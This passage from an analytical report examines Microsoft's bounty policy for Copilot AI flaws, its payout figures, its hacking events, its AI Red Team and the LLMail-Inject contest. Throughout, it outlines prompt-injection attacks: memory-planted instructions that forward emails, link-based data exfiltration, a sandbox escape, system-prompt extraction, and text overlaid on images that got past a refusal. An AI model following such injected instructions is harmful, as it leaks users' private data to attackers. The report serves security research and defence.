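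Varonis and Cato knew of no real attacks using CoSnitch or ReLeak. That is only modestly reassuring, because some of these attacks leave few traces. According to Microsoft documentation cited by Embrace The Red, changes to the workplace assistant's memory did not appear in its audit logs as of April 2026, so a company could not have used those logs to discover that its assistant had stored an attacker's instructions.

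### Is prompt injection a vulnerability or a limit of the model?

Microsoft treats prompt injection as a vulnerability when it crosses a security boundary and harms someone other than the attacker. At a live hacking event in 2025, Microsoft listed prompt injection among the categories eligible for a bonus if the flaw was rated Important or Critical.

The best argument for this rule is that nobody knows how to make a language model reliably separate instructions from data. Rehberger, who has reported such attacks to Microsoft since 2023, also says prompt injection has no deterministic fix, and he recommends limiting what an assistant can do after an injection succeeds. If Microsoft paid for every wording that worked on Copilot, it would pay repeatedly for a known weakness. It can learn more from a report that identifies a new way to extract data, because its engineers can block that method.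 For example, removing the links from Mermaid diagrams blocked Logue's method regardless of how an attacker phrased the instructions.

Willison, a software developer and blogger, describes the danger as a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Microsoft 365 Copilot has the first two by design, since it reads both a company's files and emails from strangers. Microsoft can therefore do the most about the third. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger suggests that Copilot should open web addresses on its own only if they already appear in a search index, as Google's and OpenAI's assistants do. He says this would limit large leaks without preventing all of them.

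ChatMate, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why Microsoft treats flaws that can harm other users differently from those that can't. In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, Lahav (2026) describes how he first got the assistant to run code that its safety layer normally blocked. The code ran in an isolated environment, so this step harmed no one. He then found a way out of that environment, which let an attacker use a malicious document to open a live connection to the victim's assistant, send it prompts and read the answers. The flaw, CVE-2026-32193, received a CVSS score of 8.8.

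Critics can use the same case against Microsoft, because bypassing the safety layer was part of the full attack. SearchLeak had a similar structure. Its finders, quoted in ThreatCluster's *SearchLeak attack turns Copilot Enterprise into an insider threat*, said that all three weaknesses were necessary and that the AI component linked them. Without the prompt injection, an attacker could not have exploited the two conventional bugs in this way.

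Information about how Copilot works can help attackers. Varonis discovered part of CoSnitch by asking Copilot why such an attack was impossible, and Copilot's explanation revealed an undocumented feature that made it possible. Rehberger extracted the system prompt and list of tools from Copilot in the Edge browser, noticed a tool for opening web pages, and used it to leak a user's saved memories. Microsoft pays nothing for extracting the system prompt, but Rehberger has seen the company put more and more effort into preventing it, which suggests that Microsoft sees some risk in it.

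These exclusions may also delay reports. A researcher who finds only the first part of an attack has little financial reason to report it, and could earn thousands of dollars by keeping it secret until they find a second flaw. In the meantime, Microsoft may not know about the weakness, and a criminal might find it.

Some apparent limits of the model are also ordinary design mistakes. In January 2026 Varonis published Reprompt, an attack on the consumer Copilot that could reveal a user's name, location and details from past chats. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported that the attack continued even after the victim closed the chat. One of Copilot's safeguards failed when the assistant repeated a request. Varonis researcher Dolev Taler told Ars Technica that Microsoft had "improperly designed" the safeguards and had not considered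 how an attacker might exploit the gap. Engineers can fix such a mistake even if they cannot prevent prompt injection in general.

The cases support Microsoft's rule as a way to recognise finished attacks. None of these researchers reported that Microsoft had dismissed data theft as a limit of the model, and the one documented refusal concerned the product. The critics are right that excluded weaknesses can become parts of serious attacks, but that does not mean Microsoft should pay for all of them, because it would receive many partial findings and could not easily tell which ones mattered. A small award for defeating a specific safeguard would be easier to justify, because Microsoft could check the claim and repair the safeguard.

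Microsoft's rule is hardest to defend for attacks that harm other people without stealing anything. Microsoft's own researchers found companies hiding prompts in links to influence which sources AI assistants remember and recommend, a tactic that closely resembles the earlier example of the fraudulent shop. How well this works varies between assistants and has changed over time. Companies are already trying it, whereas the people who found CoSnitch and ReLeak knew of no real attacks that used their methods.

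## What payout totals, hacking events and internal red teaming show

Microsoft publishes yearly totals for all its bounty programs, which help show how large the AI awards are by comparison. It also looks for AI flaws through its Zero Day Quest events, a public prompt injection contest, and its AI Red Team.

### Two years of payouts

Microsoft paid researchers over $20 million between July 2025 and June 2026. Both the sum and the number of people paid were records, according to ICTjournal's *Année record pour le programme de bug bounty de Microsoft* (2026). The table below compares that year with the previous year and an earlier one. The report counts for the two recent years come from Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record $17 million in bounties over the last 12 months* and eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026), and the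 oldest figures come from Microsoft (2021).

| | July 2020 – June 2021 | July 2024 – June 2025 | July 2025 – June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total paid | $13.6 million | $17 million | Over $20 million |
| Researchers paid | Over 340 | 344 | 562 |
| Eligible reports | Over 1,200 | 1,469 | 2,531 |
| Average per report | Over $10,000 | About $11,600 | About $7,900 |
| Average per researcher | About $40,000 | About $49,000 | About $36,000 |

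In the latest year, eligible reports rose by 72% but payouts rose by only about 18%, so the average payout per report fell by nearly a third. Microsoft would have had to pay about $29 million to keep the old average.

The average award may have fallen because the mix of reports changed, even if Microsoft paid the same for the same work. Suppose a company pays $20,000 for a serious flaw and $2,000 for a minor one. If it receives ten of each, the average is $11,000. If the next year brings ten serious flaws and thirty minor ones, the average drops to $6,500, even though the payment for each type of flaw is unchanged. To separate a change in the mix from a change in pay rates, outsiders would need the number of awards at each severity level in each program, which the published totals do not include.

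Microsoft cut its awards for Critical prompt injections in the consumer Copilot, but this could hardly have changed the overall average, because even 100 such awards at the present $8,000 would be only 4% of a $20 million total. The lower awards for incomplete reports, which Microsoft (2026) introduced in October, came too late to affect either year.

### Why reports increased

In December 2025, Microsoft widened its award policy to cover Critical flaws in its online services even if the faulty code belongs to another company or an open-source project. Microsoft calls the policy "In Scope by Default" and said that new services would also be in scope as soon as it released them. That should help people who study AI products, since Microsoft 365 Copilot went without a dedicated bounty for years.

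The policy initially led to over 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in awards, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. It is unclear how many of those reports earned money. At the rates in the Standard Award Policy, $800,000 would pay for 160 Critical flaws or 320 Important ones.

Even if all 300 were eligible, they would account for less than a third of the year's increase of 1,062 reports. Without them, the average would be roughly $8,600, so they would also account for only about a fifth of its fall.

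Microsoft credits the rest of the growth partly to AI. It attributed a rise in submissions in the second half of the year to an active research community and the increasing use of AI in security research, as Darth Sahara (2026) also reported in *Microsoft выплатила $20 млн за уязвимости за год*. eSecurity Planet went further, describing the increase as "driven by artificial intelligence" and suggesting that AI tools bring in many simpler reports, which would help explain the lower average. This is plausible, but none of these accounts gives the number of reports that researchers found or wrote with AI. The second half of the year also included the first six months of the wider scope and the live stage of Zero Day Quest, so the timing alone does not show that AI caused the increase.

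All 2,531 reports were eligible for awards, so worthless AI-written reports alone can't explain the growth. Other organisations have struggled with such reports. According to ITPro, the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its bounty after dozens of submissions that showed no real flaw. Microsoft may have the same problem, but its totals wouldn't show it because they exclude rejected reports.

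The payout totals also leave out disputes with researchers. A researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published working attacks on unfixed flaws in Microsoft products, alleging that the company had mishandled reports and withheld payments. Record spending is therefore weak evidence that researchers are satisfied with how Microsoft treats them.

### Copilot's place in the total

Microsoft does not appear to publish a separate payout total for Copilot. Its review of July 2024 to June 2025 described the changes to the Copilot program but did not include the amount paid, and press accounts of the following year's review give no figure either.

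Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how many AI flaws Microsoft has paid for or how much it typically paid for one. They also cannot tell whether doubling awards in November 2024 attracted more research or the later cut drove researchers away. Even a total for the Copilot program would not match the total for AI flaws, because that program also pays for ordinary web flaws, and the Dynamics 365 and Power Platform bounty pays for some prompt injections.

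The maximum awards are public, and they give some idea of Microsoft's priorities. In July 2026 Microsoft listed these among others:

| Program | Maximum award |
|---|---|
| Hyper-V, which runs separate virtual computers on one machine | $250,000 |
| Identity services, which handle logins | $100,000 |
| Azure, the cloud platform | $60,000 |
| Copilot | $30,000 |
| Microsoft 365 | $19,500 |

Copilot's maximum was the third highest of the ten cloud programs on that list. The ranking makes sense if Microsoft pays according to how much access an attacker could gain. A serious identity flaw might let someone log in as other people across many services, and a Hyper-V flaw might let one cloud customer break into another's machine. But a Critical prompt injection in Copilot earns less than a tenth of the maximum for an identity flaw.

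The largest single award in each of the two recent years was $200,000. These awards probably went to flaws in Hyper-V, as the largest award of 2020–21 did. They almost certainly did not go to AI flaws, because Microsoft caps awards in its cloud programs at $100,000.

### Zero Day Quest

Zero Day Quest is a yearly hacking event for cloud and AI products. It has two stages. In the open research challenge, anyone can submit flaws for increased awards. The live event is for invited researchers and ends at Microsoft's campus in Redmond. Microsoft launched Zero Day Quest in *Securing AI and Cloud with the Zero Day Quest* (2024) and also promised researchers direct access to its AI engineers.

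| | 2025 event | 2026 event |
|---|---|---|
| Open challenge | 19 November 2024 – 19 January 2025 | 4 August – 4 October 2025 |
| Awards available | Up to $4 million | Up to $5 million |
| Submissions, both stages | Over 600 | Almost 700 |
| Awards paid, both stages | Over $1.6 million | $2.3 million |

Microsoft paid out less than half the available money at both of its hacking events, according to its *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025) and *Zero Day Quest 2026* (2026). It paid about $3,300 per submission at the 2026 event, but that is not comparable with the $7,900 average for the whole bounty program, because the event's count appears to include submissions that earned nothing.

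Microsoft uses bonuses to steer the event toward particular flaws. The first open challenge added 50% to awards for flaws that let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges. At the 2025 live event, Microsoft doubled the award for a zero-click prompt injection that stole a user's data from Copilot, and added 50% for most other Copilot flaws. It also offered $50,000 to the first invited researcher who could read the conversation history of a particular test account. In the second open challenge, Critical flaws in Copilot and four other programs earned an extra 50%.

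Because of these bonuses and the changes to the basic awards, payouts depended heavily on timing. The basic award for a Critical prompt injection was probably still $30,000 in March 2025. If so, a zero-click attack that stole data could have earned an invited researcher $60,000 that month. In August 2025, the same attack would have earned $12,000 in the open challenge.

Microsoft's choice of guests may have favoured conventional security. For 2025, it invited the ten top-ranked researchers from each of its quarterly and annual leaderboards for Azure, Dynamics and Office, and filled other places through the open challenge. None of those leaderboards was for AI. For 2026, it changed the rules so that researchers could qualify with a recent high-level award for work on cloud or AI.

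At the 2026 live event, participants helped find and fix more than 80 high-impact "Cloud and AI" flaws. Microsoft did not say how many involved AI, even though the event included the month-long bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot. It described familiar cloud security weaknesses, namely exposed login credentials, server-side request forgery and poor separation between tenants (the areas that belong to different customers), but did not mention prompt injection. This suggests that conventional flaws made up much of the total, although Microsoft may have preferred not to discuss AI flaws it was still fixing.

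### The AI Red Team

Microsoft formed its AI Red Team in 2018. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the team reported that by October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The products included standalone models as well as finished applications, copilots and plugins.

The team starts by asking what a system can do and where people will use it. The same model carries different risks when it helps with creative writing than when it summarises patients' records. Capability also affects the risks, because a stronger model may understand an instruction disguised in a code that a weaker one can't read. The testers then work backwards from a possible harm to the ways someone might cause it.

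The paper's case studies show how wide this remit is:

- In an application that processed videos, an outdated software component allowed server-side request forgery.
- A model that accepts images refused a harmful request typed as text, but complied when the testers placed instructions on top of a picture.
- The team combined a language model with speech tools to find out whether it could automate a scam.
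- An image generator received requests for scenes such as a boss with a secretary, with no gender mentioned, so that the testers could look for stereotypes.
- The testers played a user in distress to see how a chatbot would respond.

Only the video flaw clearly resembles something a security bounty would pay for. Microsoft's bounties exclude harmful content, and in the last two cases an ordinary user could run into the problem by accident, without an attacker. The team uses automated tools to test more widely but relies on people to judge such answers, which can require knowledge of medicine, culture or language.

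One of the team's main conclusions is that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics. Simple manipulation often works, especially when it exploits the whole system and not only the model. Outside researchers found much the same in SearchLeak, where they chained prompt injection with ordinary web flaws. The paper is less useful for judging how safe Microsoft's products are, because it presents selected cases and does not give the number of flaws found or fixed.

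In April 2025 the team published *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems*, about AI systems that take actions for their users. The team tested an email assistant with long-term memory by sending it a message with hidden instructions. If the assistant stored them, it would later forward certain emails to the attacker. The attack worked about 40% of the time at first, and over 80% of the time after the testers told the assistant to check its memory before answering.

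Eight months later, Varonis reported CoSnitch, part of which planted instructions in the consumer Copilot's memory. Microsoft's own testers had published this general kind of attack well before outsiders showed the company that it worked on Copilot. Outside testing remains useful even for risks the internal team knows, because recognising a type of attack evidently does not remove it from every product.

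The documented link between Microsoft's AI Red Team and the bounties is training. Nearly 100 researchers attended sessions connected with the first Zero Day Quest. The sessions included AI bug hunting with the AI Red Team, lessons on server-side request forgery, and advice from the bounty staff. Microsoft later offered participants a session on PyRIT, the team's free tool for automating attacks on AI systems. It has not reported whether attendees went on to find more flaws.

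### LLMail-Inject

LLMail-Inject was a public contest that tested known defences against prompt injection. Microsoft organised it with the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and ETH Zurich, and opened it in December 2024 with $10,000 in prizes. Abdelnabi and colleagues described its design and results in a 2025 paper, *LLMail-Inject*.

Contestants attacked a simulated email assistant, not a Microsoft product, and could do so only by sending it an email. To win a level, they had to make the assistant send an email of their choosing to a set address without the user requesting it or the defence detecting the attack. In some levels, the attack could work only if the assistant first retrieved the malicious email from the inbox.

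The organisers tested four defences:

- Spotlighting marks or transforms outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions.
- Prompt Shields is a Microsoft classifier trained to recognise injected instructions.
- LLM-as-a-judge asks a second language model whether the text contains an attack.
- TaskTracker examines the model's internal activity for signs that it has drifted from the user's task.

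A fifth setting combined all four defences. With two language models and four email scenarios, the five settings made 40 levels. Contestants knew which defence they faced and could keep adjusting their messages, which is a harder test than replaying a fixed list of old attacks.

The contest produced 208,095 unique attacks from 839 participants, or nearly 250 each on average. The prize money, about five cents per attack, was little more than Microsoft now pays for one Critical prompt injection in Copilot. However, a bounty report has to demonstrate a working attack on a real product, while most contest entries were only attempts.

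Researchers can compare the failed attempts with the successful ones to learn which wordings get past which defences, and developers can use both to train better filters. A bounty produces no such record, because people rarely report attacks that did not work. But the contest's attack success rate would not apply to Copilot, which uses different models and has many more tools for an attacker to misuse.

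### What each method can find

The four methods differ mainly in who does the testing and what Microsoft rewards.

| Method | Well suited to finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open bounty | Complete attacks on live products, including unexpected combinations of flaws | Harmful content, unfinished attacks, and flaws in products with low awards |
| Zero Day Quest | Serious flaws in products that Microsoft wants specialists to examine | Flaws outside the chosen targets, or ones that take months to work out |
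| LLMail-Inject | Ways around particular defences, with failures recorded as well as successes | Weaknesses in the real software surrounding a model |
| AI Red Team | Problems in unreleased products, harmful content, and harm without an attacker | Attacks its staff do not think of or have no time to try |

Logue's attack through Mermaid diagrams depended on a clickable link in one Copilot feature. The LLMail-Inject assistant had no such feature, so no contestant could have found the flaw. The AI Red Team could have, but it would have had to examine that feature among many others. An open bounty brings in far more people if it covers the product, but Microsoft's did not cover this one, so Logue earned nothing.

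Neither the bounty nor Zero Day Quest pays for reports of problems like the fraudulent shop described earlier, and LLMail-Inject counted only attacks that made the assistant send an email. Unless an outsider reports such a problem for free, its discovery depends largely on whether the fairly small AI Red Team happens to look for it.

A rise in reports from the bounty or Zero Day Quest can mean that products have become less secure, that more researchers are looking, or that researchers have better tools. Microsoft could narrow down the cause for Copilot by publishing how many valid reports of AI flaws it receives each year, by type and severity, and how many researchers submitted reports.
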